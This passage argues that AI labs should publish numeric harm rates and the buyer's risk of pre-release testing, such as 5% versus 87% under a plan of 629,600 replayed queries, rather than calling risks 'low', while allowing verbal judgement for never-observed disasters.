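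A lab takes a risk with every release, whether or not it states the risk. Every version released so far had some harm rate, and every test before release had some chance of passing a bad version, which is the buyer's risk. A committee that relies on the word "low" has accepted that risk without knowing whether it is 1% or 87%. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and Lifland doubts that this is possible without many years of slowdown. They could disagree for years without either being shown wrong, because neither has committed to a specific result. A lab that states a harm rate can be shown publicly to be wrong, as OpenAI was with its forecasts for GPT-5.4, and can then find out why.

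This reply is persuasive for harms that occur often enough to count, but not for a disaster that has never happened. There, a figure such as 1 in 10 billion would make a guess look like a measurement, and a frank verbal judgement is better. For the harms it can count, the lab can reduce false confidence by publishing the range of results along with the assumptions. If it uses the basic plan of 629,600 replayed queries, it should report together that the buyer's risk is 5% if its forecasts are accurate and 87% if they are five times too low.
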